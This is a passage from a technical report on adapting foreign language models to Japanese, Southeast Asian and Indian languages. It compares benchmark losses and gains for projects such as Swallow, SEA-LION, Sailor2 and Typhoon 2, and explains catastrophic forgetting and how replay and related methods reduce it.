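| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba's assistant | +4.6 | 0.694, not higher |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Alibaba's assistant | +3.6 | 0.732, lower |

Knowledge of Japan improved in every model. The GPT-OSS models gained about three times as much as the Qwen3 models, perhaps partly because they were trained on twice as much Japanese text.

On AIME, Swallow LLM reports gains of 23.3 points for the smaller GPT-OSS model and 15.0 for the larger one, or 14 and 9 more correct answers out of 60. The smaller model's gain is well beyond sampling error, and the larger model's is close to the limit. Japanese text contributed little to either gain. Okazaki reports that AIME accuracy rose markedly during reinforcement learning, as the reasoning traces grew longer. A test on the smallest Qwen3 model suggests that this stage mostly made correct answers more reliable. When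 the team gave the model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, its lead over the version without reinforcement learning shrank.

Such gains make losses harder to find, because they can offset whatever continued pretraining took away. For GPT-OSS, the team released the versions produced by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the one produced by continued pretraining alone. Swallow LLM says in its model card that the training prevented catastrophic forgetting in mathematics and coding. Outsiders can check that claim for the whole process, but not for the continued pretraining on 419 billion tokens. Users may not care about the difference, but it matters to a developer who wants to copy that first stage and cannot afford the others.

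The worst result is the 120-billion-weight model's 8.6-point fall on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. That is 17 fewer correct answers out of 198, just within the rough 95% margin of 9 points for two independent scores. The model's score on the Japanese version of the test rose, which is another reason to doubt that it lost scientific knowledge. The team has not explained the fall but suspects its own use of greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Reasoning models sometimes fail to finish their reasoning under that setting, and in May 2026 the leaderboard switched to random sampling for them.

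The developers aimed to beat Qwen3 in Japanese while matching it in English, according to the Swallow Project, but the 8B and 30B-A3B models fell short in English. (30B-A3B means about 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token.) Swallow LLM says it puts Japanese first, and concedes that there may still be room to improve the continued pretraining.

Neither shortfall is evidence of forgetting, because both models started from pretrained-only versions of Qwen3. The team tested the 8B model at every stage, and continued pretraining raised almost all its scores. Part of that rise must come from the reasoning examples, because the starting model had not been through Alibaba's post-training, which includes such examples. The 32B Swallow, which did start from Alibaba's assistant, beat that assistant on many English tests and on every Japanese test except translation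 into English, where it was 0.1 points behind.

### Outside the project's own tests

On the project's own tests, every English score fell in 2023, but by 2026 the losses were small and uneven. Those tests leave out some abilities that the base models had, and the model cards list several. The team did not train GPT-OSS Swallow to use tools, and advises anyone who needs that to do further post-training. It also did not train the model on different levels of reasoning effort, and recommends leaving the setting on medium. It did not train the model beyond 32,000 tokens or test it on long documents. Qwen3 Swallow has no switch for turning reasoning off.

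For a company that wants a Japanese-language agent to search its files and fill in forms, losing tool use might matter more than losing a few points on English trivia. The leaderboard doesn't test tool use, so its averages would not show that loss. It doesn't test safety either, and both model cards carry a warning that the team has not tuned the models for safety.

An outside test in July 2026 found much larger gaps. *JOR-Bench* (2026) covers operations research, the mathematics of problems such as how to schedule deliveries or divide a budget under constraints. Its comparison of Swallow with Qwen3 gives these average differences in accuracy, in points:

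| Size | Questions in English | Questions in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | −18.7 | −23.5 |
| 32B | −13.7 | −7.4 |

The 32B figures are more worrying because they compare the localized model with the foreign model it was built from. The English score fell by 13.7 points, more than twice the average loss of the smallest Llama 2 model in 2023, although this drop comes from one specialized field. Even in Japanese, the localized model did worse than the original.

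The results varied by dataset, model size and coding library. On OptMATH, a set of hard optimization problems, the 32B Swallow beat Qwen3 by 16.1 points in English and 25.6 in Japanese. On MAMO, another dataset, Qwen3 led in the main results, but the 32B Swallow led when the models used either PuLP or Pyomo, two Python libraries for setting up such problems. At 8B, Swallow led with PuLP but not with Pyomo. This dependence on the library suggests that some of Qwen3's lead comes from coding conventions rather than Swallow's loss of mathematical ability. A developer could probably fix the conventions with a modest number of examples.

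*JOR-Bench* treats the comparison as a test of Japanese continued pretraining, but the models also went through Swallow's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the latter using only mathematics problems. Any of these three stages could have weakened the ability to turn a business problem into a working program. The team released a version of Qwen3 Swallow 32B from each stage, and testing all three would show where the loss occurred.

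## What did Southeast Asian and Indian projects give up?

Japanese developers add one language to a foreign model, and the web has a great deal of text in that language. Developers in Southeast Asia and India usually add several languages at once, some with hardly any text. Three Southeast Asian projects have published figures that show how much capability a model can lose in the process: SEA-LION, from AI Singapore; Sailor2, from a group led by Singapore's Sea AI Lab; and Typhoon 2, from the Thai company SCB 10X. The base models in these comparisons all date from 2024, and AI Singapore has since moved to newer ones.

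### English after continued pretraining

*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Singapore built the third version of its models from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The team chose the mix of training text after short trials on 10 billion tokens each. It also tested Sailor2 and its base model, Qwen2.5, the same way as its own models, so the three columns below are comparable. *Sailor2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe for that model.

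| | SEA-LION v3 8B | SEA-LION v3 9B | Sailor2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, pretrained only | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Tokens | 200 billion | 200 billion | 500 billion |
| Mix | 55% regional, 25% English, 20% code | the same | 80% regional, 20% mostly English and Chinese, no code |
| Regional average | 35.4 → 41.4 | 41.5 → 48.7 | 42.0 → 42.6 |
| English average | 13.9 → 16.6 | 21.2 → 22.4 | 25.0 → 17.7 |
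| Competition mathematics | 5.1 → 9.9 | 13.1 → 9.9 | 18.9 → 7.0 |
| Instruction following | 12.7 → 16.6 | 20.4 → 30.1 | 33.7 → 22.0 |

The regional average comes from an earlier edition of SEA-HELM and covers Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The English average covers six tests from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, including the mathematics and instruction-following tests in the last two rows. None of the six involves programming.

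On these figures, the two SEA-LION models improved in the region's languages and lost nothing on average in English. Ng and colleagues credit the English text that made up 25% of the training mix. But the Gemma-based model's English average includes a rise of almost ten points in instruction following, and its average on the other five tests fell by 0.4. Its mathematics score dropped by a quarter, even though a fifth of the training text was code.

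The Llama column has a different problem. AI Singapore ran continued pretraining on Meta's finished assistant, not on the model the column uses as its baseline. Compared with the assistant's English average of 27.9, English fell by 11.3 points. English instruction following fell from 77.0 to 16.6 and mathematics from 17.5 to 9.9, while a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 29.4 to 27.6. Most of the damage was therefore to what Meta's post-training had added, and AIST's slides describe a similar loss in reasoning models.

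AI Singapore then recovered nearly all of the lost capability through fine-tuning. The first round used about 9.5 million examples, mainly English reasoning, mathematics and code. The second used 7.3 million, of which 5 million were in Southeast Asian languages. After both rounds, the model's English average was 27.8, level with Meta's assistant. It scored slightly higher than Meta's assistant on instruction following, at 78.8, but was still about three points behind on graduate-level science. The team then merged the model with several other assistants, including Meta's, and the released version reached 30.4.

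The gains of the finished models are harder to interpret. The published regional average for Google's Gemma assistant is 55.3, which is lower than nine of the ten regional scores listed beside it. A plain mean of those ten scores gives a gain of 3.7 points for the Gemma-based SEA-LION and 11.7 for the Llama-based one, compared with the published 14.0 and 20.4. The English comparison is also flawed. Google's assistant scored 0.2 in competition mathematics, although the pretrained-only version scored 13.1, so the grading program probably failed to parse the assistant's answers. Without that test, the Gemma-based SEA-LION's lead in English shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.1.

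### A small change in perplexity and a large fall in mathematics

Sailor2 lost far more of its English ability than SEA-LION did, but its developers' measurements barely show it. They tested knowledge and reasoning only in Southeast Asian languages, and judged the model's English by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

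The project's *Sailor2 Technical Report* (2025) shows English perplexity rising 3.5%, from 13.17 for Qwen2.5 7B to 13.63 for the localized model. In the team's earlier *Sailor* (2024), Dou, Liu and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5 on 200 to 400 billion tokens, and the perplexity of their 7-billion-weight model rose by 8%. For Sailor2, the team added layers to the base model before training, partly to protect its English and Chinese, and described the remaining loss as minor.

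In Ng and colleagues' tests, the same model's English average fell by 7.3 points, or 29%, and its mathematics score fell by 63%. These losses are compatible with the perplexity result because perplexity averages over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict. A model can still write fluent English after losing much of its ability to solve hard problems, so a developer who measures only perplexity could miss a serious loss.

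The lack of code in Sailor2's training data is an obvious possible explanation for its loss. Dou and colleagues left code out because they wanted a good general model in many languages, not a coding model. But Sailor2 was also trained on two and a half times as many tokens as SEA-LION v3, with a smaller share of English. Its base model, Qwen2.5, also had the highest mathematics score of the three base models, so that score had the most room to fall. Nobody has trained the same model with and without the code to test whether leaving it out caused the loss.

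Fine-tuning restored SEA-LION's English but not Sailor2's. The finished 8B Sailor2 assistant scored 37.5 in English instruction following, while Alibaba's scored 76.3. About a third of Sailor2's fine-tuning examples were in English, and less than 12% of the whole set dealt with code, mathematics or data.

People who use the model in Thai or Burmese may have noticed little of this loss. On chat requests translated into eight Southeast Asian languages, Sailor2's 8B assistant beat GPT-4o 49% of the time, while Alibaba's 7B assistant beat it 25% of the time. Sailor2 had the higher win rate even on coding (42% to 28%) and mathematics (42% to 22%). However, GPT-4o also judged the answers, and a judge like that may give more credit for fluent writing in the right language than for a correct proof.

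### Typhoon 2 and the missing examples

At SCB 10X, Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues (2024) worked on a smaller scale. For *Typhoon 2*, they collected about 17 billion tokens of selected Thai text, trained on a sample of it because they were short of computing power, and mixed in an equal amount of English. They tested the continued pretraining only on Thai exams, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 45.8% to 51.2% and Qwen2.5 7B from 55.7% to 58.9%, so we don't know whether the models lost any English ability at that stage.

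Their comparison of finished assistants does cover both languages. The table gives the difference in points between each Typhoon 2 model and the foreign developer's own assistant.

| Test | Llama-based, Thai | Llama-based, English | Qwen-based, Thai | Qwen-based, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | +26.6 | +18.6 | +31.5 | +3.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +14.0 | +1.0 | +38.0 | −7.0 |
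| Programming (HumanEval) | +6.7 | +1.2 | −4.2 | −1.8 |
| Programming (MBPP) | −3.8 | −3.9 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | +14.6 | −1.2 | +5.9 | −3.5 |

Thai users gained a lot, especially in mathematics, and English users lost a little in instruction following. The only loss that stands out is the Qwen-based model's seven-point drop in competition mathematics. When the models were set to answer more randomly, Typhoon 2 kept to Thai in 98% of its responses, compared with just 11% for Meta's assistant. Both Typhoon models were also better overall than their foreign counterparts at calling outside tools, a skill the Swallow team left untrained in its GPT-OSS models.

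The mathematics results depended on training data that SCB 10X added late. After fine-tuning on about 400,000 general examples, the Llama-based model solved only 39.1% of the English arithmetic problems, compared with 62.4% for Meta's assistant, and SCB 10X also noticed a drop in coding. The team then added 250,000 coding and 200,000 mathematics examples. The arithmetic score rose to 81.0%, competition mathematics from 16.3% to 49.0%, and one of the programming scores from 49.7% to 63.7%. General instruction following did not decline. For the 70-billion-weight model, 110,000 such examples were enough.

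If the team had stopped one step earlier, its results would have looked like strong evidence that localization destroys mathematical ability. In fact, the model lacked the kind of practice that Meta had given its own assistant. The skill may still have been in the weights, or it may just have been easy to teach again, but the difference hardly matters to a developer.

A later experiment from SCB 10X shows that even light training can do a lot of harm. In *Typhoon T1*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Typhoon 2 on 55,677 examples, mainly in English. They did this once with ordinary answers and once with the same answers rewritten by other models as long, structured reasoning.

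| | Arithmetic | Programming | Instruction following | Graduate science | Thai exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 57.3 | 63.5 | 69.3 | 25.0 | 32.7 |
| Ordinary answers | 20.6 | 46.2 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| Long reasoning | 62.0 | 69.8 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 22.8 |

Taveekitworachai and colleagues see symptoms of catastrophic forgetting in the middle row, but some of the drop must have another cause. The science test offers four choices, so a model that had forgotten all its science could still get 25% by guessing. A score of 16.7% suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. Still, training on fewer than 56,000 badly suited examples lowered the scores more than training on hundreds of billions of tokens did in the other projects. In the last column, training on English also weakened the model's Thai, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

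### Long documents

Localized models can also lose the ability to use long texts, because developers save computing power by training on short passages. Sailor2's continued pretraining used windows of about 4,000 tokens. On a test of finding and combining facts in a 32,000-token document, Qwen2.5 7B scored 78.6 and Sailor2 8B scored 9.6.

The Sailor2 team then trained the model on 4 billion tokens of longer documents, less than 1% of the original amount, and the score recovered to 54.6. The 20B version did better, with its score falling from 85.1 to 46.6 and then recovering to 79.5. With documents of 128,000 tokens, it scored higher than the Qwen model it came from.

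How much Typhoon 2's maximum document length shrank depended on the base model. It fell from about 128,000 tokens to about 90,000 with Llama but stayed at 128,000 with Qwen, although SCB 10X used the same short windows for both. The averages in the tables above don't reflect this difference, which would matter to a lawyer with a long contract.

### Many languages in one model, some with little text

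Dou and colleagues cleaned 96 snapshots of the public web, which produced datasets of very unequal size. They used only part of the large datasets and repeated the small ones. These are the amounts for the first and larger stage of Sailor2's training, in billions of tokens.

| Language | Collected | Used | Used ÷ collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 475 | 102 | 0.2 |
| Indonesian | 325 | 94 | 0.3 |
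| Thai | 61 | 92 | 1.5 |
| Malay | 11 | 21 | 1.9 |
| Tagalog | 4.4 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Burmese | 6.5 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| Khmer | 1.7 | 6.5 | 3.8 |

Sailor2 was trained on the average Khmer page almost four times. Six languages with even less data, such as Lao and Javanese, were added only in a short second stage, with between 20 million and 330 million tokens each. Each Swallow model had roughly 90 to 190 billion tokens of Japanese. Sailor2 had about that much text in each of Vietnamese, Indonesian and Thai, mixed together in one training run, and those three languages account for most of its 500 billion tokens.

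The balance between languages matters as well as the total. In *SailCompass*, Guo, Dou and colleagues (2024) compared regional and general models in three Southeast Asian languages and concluded that a balanced language mix produces better regional models.

Small languages gained the most from localization. The Sailor2 team gave Qwen2.5 7B and Sailor2 8B identical post-training so that most of the difference between them would come from continued pretraining, though Sailor2 also had extra layers. The share of chat responses that beat GPT-4o's rose from 33% to 40% in Indonesian, but from 11% to 43% in Khmer and from 21% to 56% in Lao. The Lao gain is striking for a language with so little text, and its closeness to Thai may have helped. Exam scores in the *Sailor2 Technical Report* follow the same pattern, rising from 35.9 to 57.1 in Javanese and slipping from 66.4 to 65.6 in Vietnamese, which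 Qwen already handled well.

Small languages have almost no ready-made fine-tuning examples, so developers translate examples from other languages. The Sailor2 team used GPT-4o to translate a large English collection into 15 regional languages. When the team did the same with preference data, the Lao and Khmer translations were badly formatted and full of emojis, so it switched to a DeepSeek model for those two languages. For Typhoon 2, SCB 10X stopped translating general English instructions because the translations made the model invent facts, though it still used translated mathematics and code. Ng and colleagues used Google's and Alibaba's assistants to write their 5 million regional examples. All these methods give the base model more text to learn a language from, but they also fill the fine-tuning data with text produced by other foreign models.

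When one model covers many languages, its performance in some of the region's own languages can also fall. AI Singapore's smaller Nemotron-based model, released in 2026, scored 75.3 on Tamil language understanding, up from 19.4 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. But its knowledge scores fell from 61.6 to 53.3 in Malay and from 63.3 to 55.5 in Vietnamese. The larger model's knowledge scores rose in every language tested, so extra capacity may reduce competition between languages. Neither model's continued pretraining included Filipino, but both improved in Filipino overall, which *SEA-LION-v4.8* attributes to transfer from other languages.

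English losses are not generally larger in these many-language models than in the Japanese ones. The best comparison is Gemma 2 9B, because the Swallow team and AI Singapore both adapted it. The Japanese version's English average fell by 0.2 points. The version with ten regional languages gained 1.3 points, but lost 0.4 when the instruction-following test is excluded. The two teams used different English tests, but both results are close to zero. Sailor2 lost more English ability than any Swallow model did on the Swallow project's own averages, and its training data had the most repeated text and no code. It was also trained for much longer, so the loss can't be attributed to the number of languages or the repeated text alone.

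### India

There is less evidence from India. Evon lost points in English when Gnani.AI enlarged its vocabulary, but soon regained them. The older Hindi model OpenHathi nearly tied with Llama 2 7B on MILU, so adapting it to Hindi gave it almost no advantage on that test, though it may have improved its fluency. Two cases are too few to say whether Indian projects lose more than others.

### Projects without an English comparison

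AI Singapore has changed SEA-LION's base model repeatedly, using Llama 3 for version 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 for version 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 for version 4, and Nemotron 3 for version 4.8. A practical reason to switch is that newer models can match older localized ones on local tasks. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) reports that version 2 scored 51.6% on local exam questions, while Meta's next assistant of the same size scored 52.3% without any localization. But a new base model has different abilities to lose, so version 3's fairly good English results are not evidence of how later versions perform.

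The report on version 3 had a full table of English scores, but the English comparison is missing for those successors. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a cheaper way to build Southeast Asian models, AI Singapore trained the Gemma-based fourth version on about 500 billion tokens and the Qwen-based one on 100 billion, and had published no technical report on either by early 2026. For version 4.8, AI Singapore included English reasoning, mathematics and code in the training mix to preserve what Nemotron could already do, but its report gives no English results, so it cannot show whether this worked.

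*OpenThaiGPT 1.6 and R1* (Yuenyong, Chay-intr and Viriyayudhakorn, 2025) reports mathematics and coding scores in Thai and English for a Thai project's models, but not for the two foreign models they were built from. The project's 72-billion-weight model can therefore only be compared with its predecessor, which was also built from Qwen2.5. Its mathematics score barely changed in English, from 83.2 to 82.0, but fell from 62.0 to 43.2 in Thai, while its Thai coding score rose from 12.6 to 32.4. Pipatanakul and colleagues did compare the earlier 7-billion-weight version with the foreign model it was built from, Alibaba's assistant. The Thai version scored 13 points lower in English arithmetic and 18 points higher in Thai arithmetic.

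These gaps matter for the third link in the argument, that fear of losing capability holds developers back. Developers who were very afraid of losing English ability would presumably measure it before and after training. They may do so privately, and the Sailor2 team enlarged its model partly to avoid such a loss. But AI Singapore stopped reporting English scores between versions 3 and 4.8, which would be odd if English were its main worry.

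## Why does training on a new language erase old skills, and what reduces the loss?

The amount of training evidently does not by itself determine how much of its old skills a model loses. Sailor2 lost more than a quarter of its English score, while the Gemma-based SEA-LION lost almost nothing, although both projects trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

The same weights help a language model predict an English sentence, a line of code and a Thai proverb. At each step of continued pretraining, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text. A program then measures the prediction error, called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. If the batch contains only Thai, the loss doesn't measure how these adjustments affect the model's English. The program may change a weight that is important for long division because the change makes Thai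 spelling slightly easier to predict.

### What a change of weights costs

A standard approximation shows when such shifts do harm. Let θ stand for the model's weights before localization, Δθ for the change that training makes to them, and ΔL for the resulting rise in loss on an old task, such as predicting English text. For a small change,

ΔL ≈ gᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the old loss along each weight. H, the Hessian, is a square table of curvatures, the rates at which those slopes change as the weights move. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a single number. After long pretraining, a model should be near a minimum of its old loss, where the slopes are close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes and leaves ΔL ≈ ½ΔθᵀHΔθ. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies this form to models fine-tuned on one task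 after another.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and its old loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first as along the second. Let H have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If training changes the weights by *a* and *b*, the old loss rises by ½(100*a*² + *b*²). Assume the model learns the new language with any *a* and *b* that sum to 0.2.

| Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Rise in old loss |
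|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

All three changes teach the new language equally well, but the first does 100 times as much damage as the last. Training on new text alone ends at the middle row, because both weights help equally and so move equally. Replay adds some old text to the batches. At the middle row, the old loss has a slope of 10 along the first weight and only 0.1 along the second, so the old text pushes the first weight back hard and barely moves the second. The new text keeps the sum of the weights near 0.2, so the model ends up close to the bottom row.

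*Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) states that, where the approximation holds, a model avoids forgetting only if its weights move in directions along which the old loss is flat. The distance they move is a poorer guide. It sets only an upper limit on forgetting, since ΔL cannot exceed half the largest curvature times the squared length of the change. In the bottom row of the table, the weights move further in total than in the middle row (0.2 against 0.14), but the old loss rises only one twenty-fifth as much.

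The formula holds only for small changes. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), which uses the same ceiling, warns that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for larger ones, and *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) reports that part of the error grows with the cube of the change. Sailor2's continued pretraining on 500 billion tokens was too large a change for anyone to calculate its losses this way. The curvature of the old loss is also not enough to predict forgetting. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that networks trained on the same first task forgot very different amounts depending on the second task, as expected if the direction of the change matters.

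### Where the damage lies

Some of the worst damage happens almost as soon as training starts. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on about 4.7 billion tokens of Basque, with and without English as 20% of the mix. Besides Basque exam and quiz questions, they tested in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In one of these tests, the prompt gives several short lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and the model has to give the largest number in a new list, which requires no Basque or English.

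| Training | Basque perplexity (lower is better) | Basque questions, % correct | In-context learning, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 7B) | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| English in the first 10% of steps only | 3.08 | 35.1 | 42.9 |

The first two trained models have nearly the same perplexity, but the one trained only on Basque gained just 1.5 points on Basque questions. Leaving out English hurt its performance on those questions, presumably because the model could no longer use the solved examples in the prompt.

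In-context learning fell to nearly zero within the first few steps and then recovered slowly. Without English, the weights moved further in the first ten steps than they did in the entire run with English. This explains why English in the first tenth of training was enough. Elhady and colleagues got similar results without English by repeatedly averaging the weights with their earlier values, which slows the drift. How often to average depended on the language.

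The early collapse may mostly affect base models that start with little ability in the new language. Llama 3.1 8B already predicted Basque well, and leaving out English reduced its in-context score only from 42.0 to 41.2. In Arabic, Llama 2's score fell from 44.7 to 32.6 even with English in the training mix, so including English does not fully prevent the loss.

A second explanation is that much of the damage occurs in the output embeddings. Each token in the model's vocabulary has a row of weights there, which is used to compute the token's score as a candidate for the next token. Korean text almost never contains the English word "harvest", so nearly every step of Korean training pushes that word's row slightly towards a lower score. Adam, the usual method for updating weights, divides each push by its typical size, so tiny pushes that always point the same way can move a weight about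 as far as large ones.

Adam multiplies the full step by roughly *s*/(*s* + ε), where *s* is the typical size of the push and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. For a token that the new text never uses, *s* might be 5 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 83% of a full step. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, which cuts that token's step to 0.05% of a full step.

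They tried this on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, trained on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. The new setting removed 39.4 to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of the models, which on average learned Korean at least as well as they did without it. The eighth, the smallest, collapsed at its usual learning rate. But in a larger set of runs with a model of 410 million weights, the setting removed little of the forgetting in two of six runs, and those two also learned less Korean.

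Han and colleagues froze parts of five models during training to check where the forgetting occurs. Freezing the output weights that received the smallest pushes removed 31 to 51% of the forgetting, while freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network removed 0.4 to 12.3%. A developer can also estimate the risk in advance by measuring how much of the old text consists of tokens that are rare in the new text. For the 410-million-weight model, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and loss on the old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The share ranked the three correctly but did not predict that Korean would be so much worse than code.

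Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, found damage in the middle of the network instead. They trained Gemma 3 4B on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages, which reduced its reading comprehension in the trained languages from 69.9% to 60.2%. They then restored the original weights in six neighbouring layers at a time and kept the trained weights in the rest. ChrF, the translation score in the table, measures overlap between strings of characters on a scale from 0 to 100.

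| Layers restored (of 34) | Comprehension | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10 to 15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 27 to 32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |

Restoring layers 10 to 15 recovered about three-fifths of the lost comprehension but lost some of the translation gains from training. In models each trained on one language family, freezing those layers from the start kept comprehension at 71.1%, slightly above the original model. Ahuja and Blevins got mixed results when they froze the layers that had looked best for translation. Freezing layers to protect one skill may limit gains in another.

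These accounts conflict on whether the worst damage is in the output embeddings or the middle layers, and on whether a developer can repair it afterwards. Copying back old layers worked for Ahuja and Blevins, but when Han and colleagues tried to undo the drift in the output rows after training, they reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Their explanation is that the remaining drift in those rows had come to compensate for the damage during training, so correcting part of it disrupts that compensation.

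The choice of text may explain part of the disagreement. When Han and colleagues trained on English instructions, which use familiar vocabulary, the damage shifted from the output embeddings to the body of the network. Ahuja and Blevins's 32 languages included English and many others in the Latin alphabet, so their mix probably left fewer tokens unused. The tests also differed, with one measuring loss on English text and the other measuring answers about passages in languages such as Hindi. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same model, and Han and colleagues leave open whether the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, contribute separately to the damage.

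### Replay and how much of it to use

A developer could try to avoid the damage by lowering the learning rate. When Elhady and colleagues cut it to a tenth in the Basque-only run, in-context learning rose from 20.1 to 29.4, still far below the original 44.7. The model also learned much less Basque, with a perplexity of 8.29 instead of 3.58. Replay works better, and even a small amount helps.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) provides the clearest measurements, though from a very small model with 405 million weights. After pretraining on 300 billion tokens of English, the model had an English loss of 2.17. The researchers then trained it on a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, combining German with different shares of replayed English, so each replayed token displaced a German one.

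| English share | English loss | Forgetting removed | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | – | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 53% | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 71% | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 79% | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 88% | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 95% | 1.22 |

The first 1% of replay removed more than half of the forgetting and barely reduced performance in German. Beyond 10%, each further gain in English came with a noticeably larger loss in German. Without replay, switching to German caused about five times as much forgetting as switching to a newer collection of English text (1.39 against 0.27). In the easier English-to-English switch, a model with 10 billion weights forgot only slightly less (0.23) than the small one, which is another reason not to rely on size alone to prevent forgetting.

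Adding general text to the training mix limits the rise in a model's loss more than the drop in its scores on skill tests. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on about 12 billion tokens. With German text alone, its loss on general text rose by 0.419 and its accuracy on multiple-choice tests of older skills fell by 10.8 points. When general text made up 32% of the mix, the rise in loss shrank by 95%, to 0.019, but accuracy still fell by 3.9 points. Loss on German was only slightly higher, at 1.807 instead of 1.793. With a 35-billion-weight Qwen, the same share of general text reduced the drop in accuracy from 9.1 to 4.4 points, and the model predicted German slightly better than when trained on German alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in German may be chance.

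Much of the capability loss from localization is therefore avoidable, but these models still lost about four points with a third of the training budget used for replay. The right share of replay depends on the base model and on how much the new text differs from its original training data. *Krutrim LLM* (2025), a report on an Indian model, suggests starting with 25% original data and adjusting the share according to how much the model forgets. The Swallow team used 10% English in 2023, while in 2026 more than half of its mix was English, mathematics, code and reasoning.

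Thede and colleagues also tried adjusting the share of general text, or replay, according to the model's progress. Their method scores each piece of German by how much the model still has to learn from it, judged against a copy trained only on German. It scores each piece of general text by how much worse the model now predicts it than the original model did. At each step, the model trains on the highest-scoring half of the available pieces. The replay share starts at zero, because the model has not yet forgotten anything, and reaches 19 to 32% by the end.

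When NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight Nemotron was trained on legal text, this method reduced the drop on the skill tests to 4.9 points, compared with 6.7 for a fixed 10% of replay, and the model learned the new material equally well. For Qwen3.5-9B in German, it did worse than a fixed 32% of replay, with a drop of 6.1 points. The method also requires an extra training run to make the yardstick, and the model must process twice as much text as it trains on. Using a smaller model to select the text for a larger one reduces the computation needed.

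Replay can also determine whether localization improves the skills it is meant to improve. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) adapted Mistral's Ministral 3 models to Swedish journalism with 8.5 billion tokens of newspaper text. They tested the models on editors' tasks, such as writing headlines and summaries, and on a general-knowledge quiz. The 3-billion-weight base model averaged 39.7. Training on news alone lowered the average to 37.0, making the model worse at the newspaper work it was being adapted for. When code, English and general Swedish text each made up 10% of the mix, the average rose to 41.5.

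Six of the seven mixes with replay scored higher than the base model, four of them by only about 0.3 points. The seventh, which had English and general Swedish but no code, scored below it at 39.0. These differences are too small for the ranking of the mixes to mean much, but the drop without any replay is larger.

### When the original text is secret

Alibaba, Meta and most other developers of open-weight models do not publish their pretraining text, so a localization team has to replay a substitute. For Qwen, Thede and colleagues used NVIDIA's published data. The original model is near a minimum of the loss on its own training text but not on the substitute, so the slope g in the formula above is no longer close to zero. Training can then lower the loss on the substitute by learning its peculiarities, without preserving the old skills. Thede and colleagues suggest that this is one reason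 their method protected Qwen's test scores less well than its loss.

A language model can also write its own replay text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 3.2 1B assistant with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the beginnings of a medical abstract, an article on Cinderella and a Python program. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and added a penalty for any change in its predictions on the self-written text. The penalty almost entirely eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the model still learned Verilog.

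The penalty worked equally well on substitute text from OLMo 3, a model with public training data. Ordinary next-word training on the same text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suspect that this training forced the model to learn another unfamiliar kind of text, whereas the penalty only discourages changes to its predictions. For a team working with a base model whose training data is secret, the training method used on the replay text may matter more than the text's source.

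Replay takes extra computing. The team must generate the text and obtain the original model's predictions on it, and in most of these experiments each batch of new text came with a batch of replay. But replay also lets developers train at a high learning rate without much forgetting, which reduces the number of training steps. All the models had about a billion weights or fewer, and none of the experiments was a localization project with hundreds of billions of tokens.

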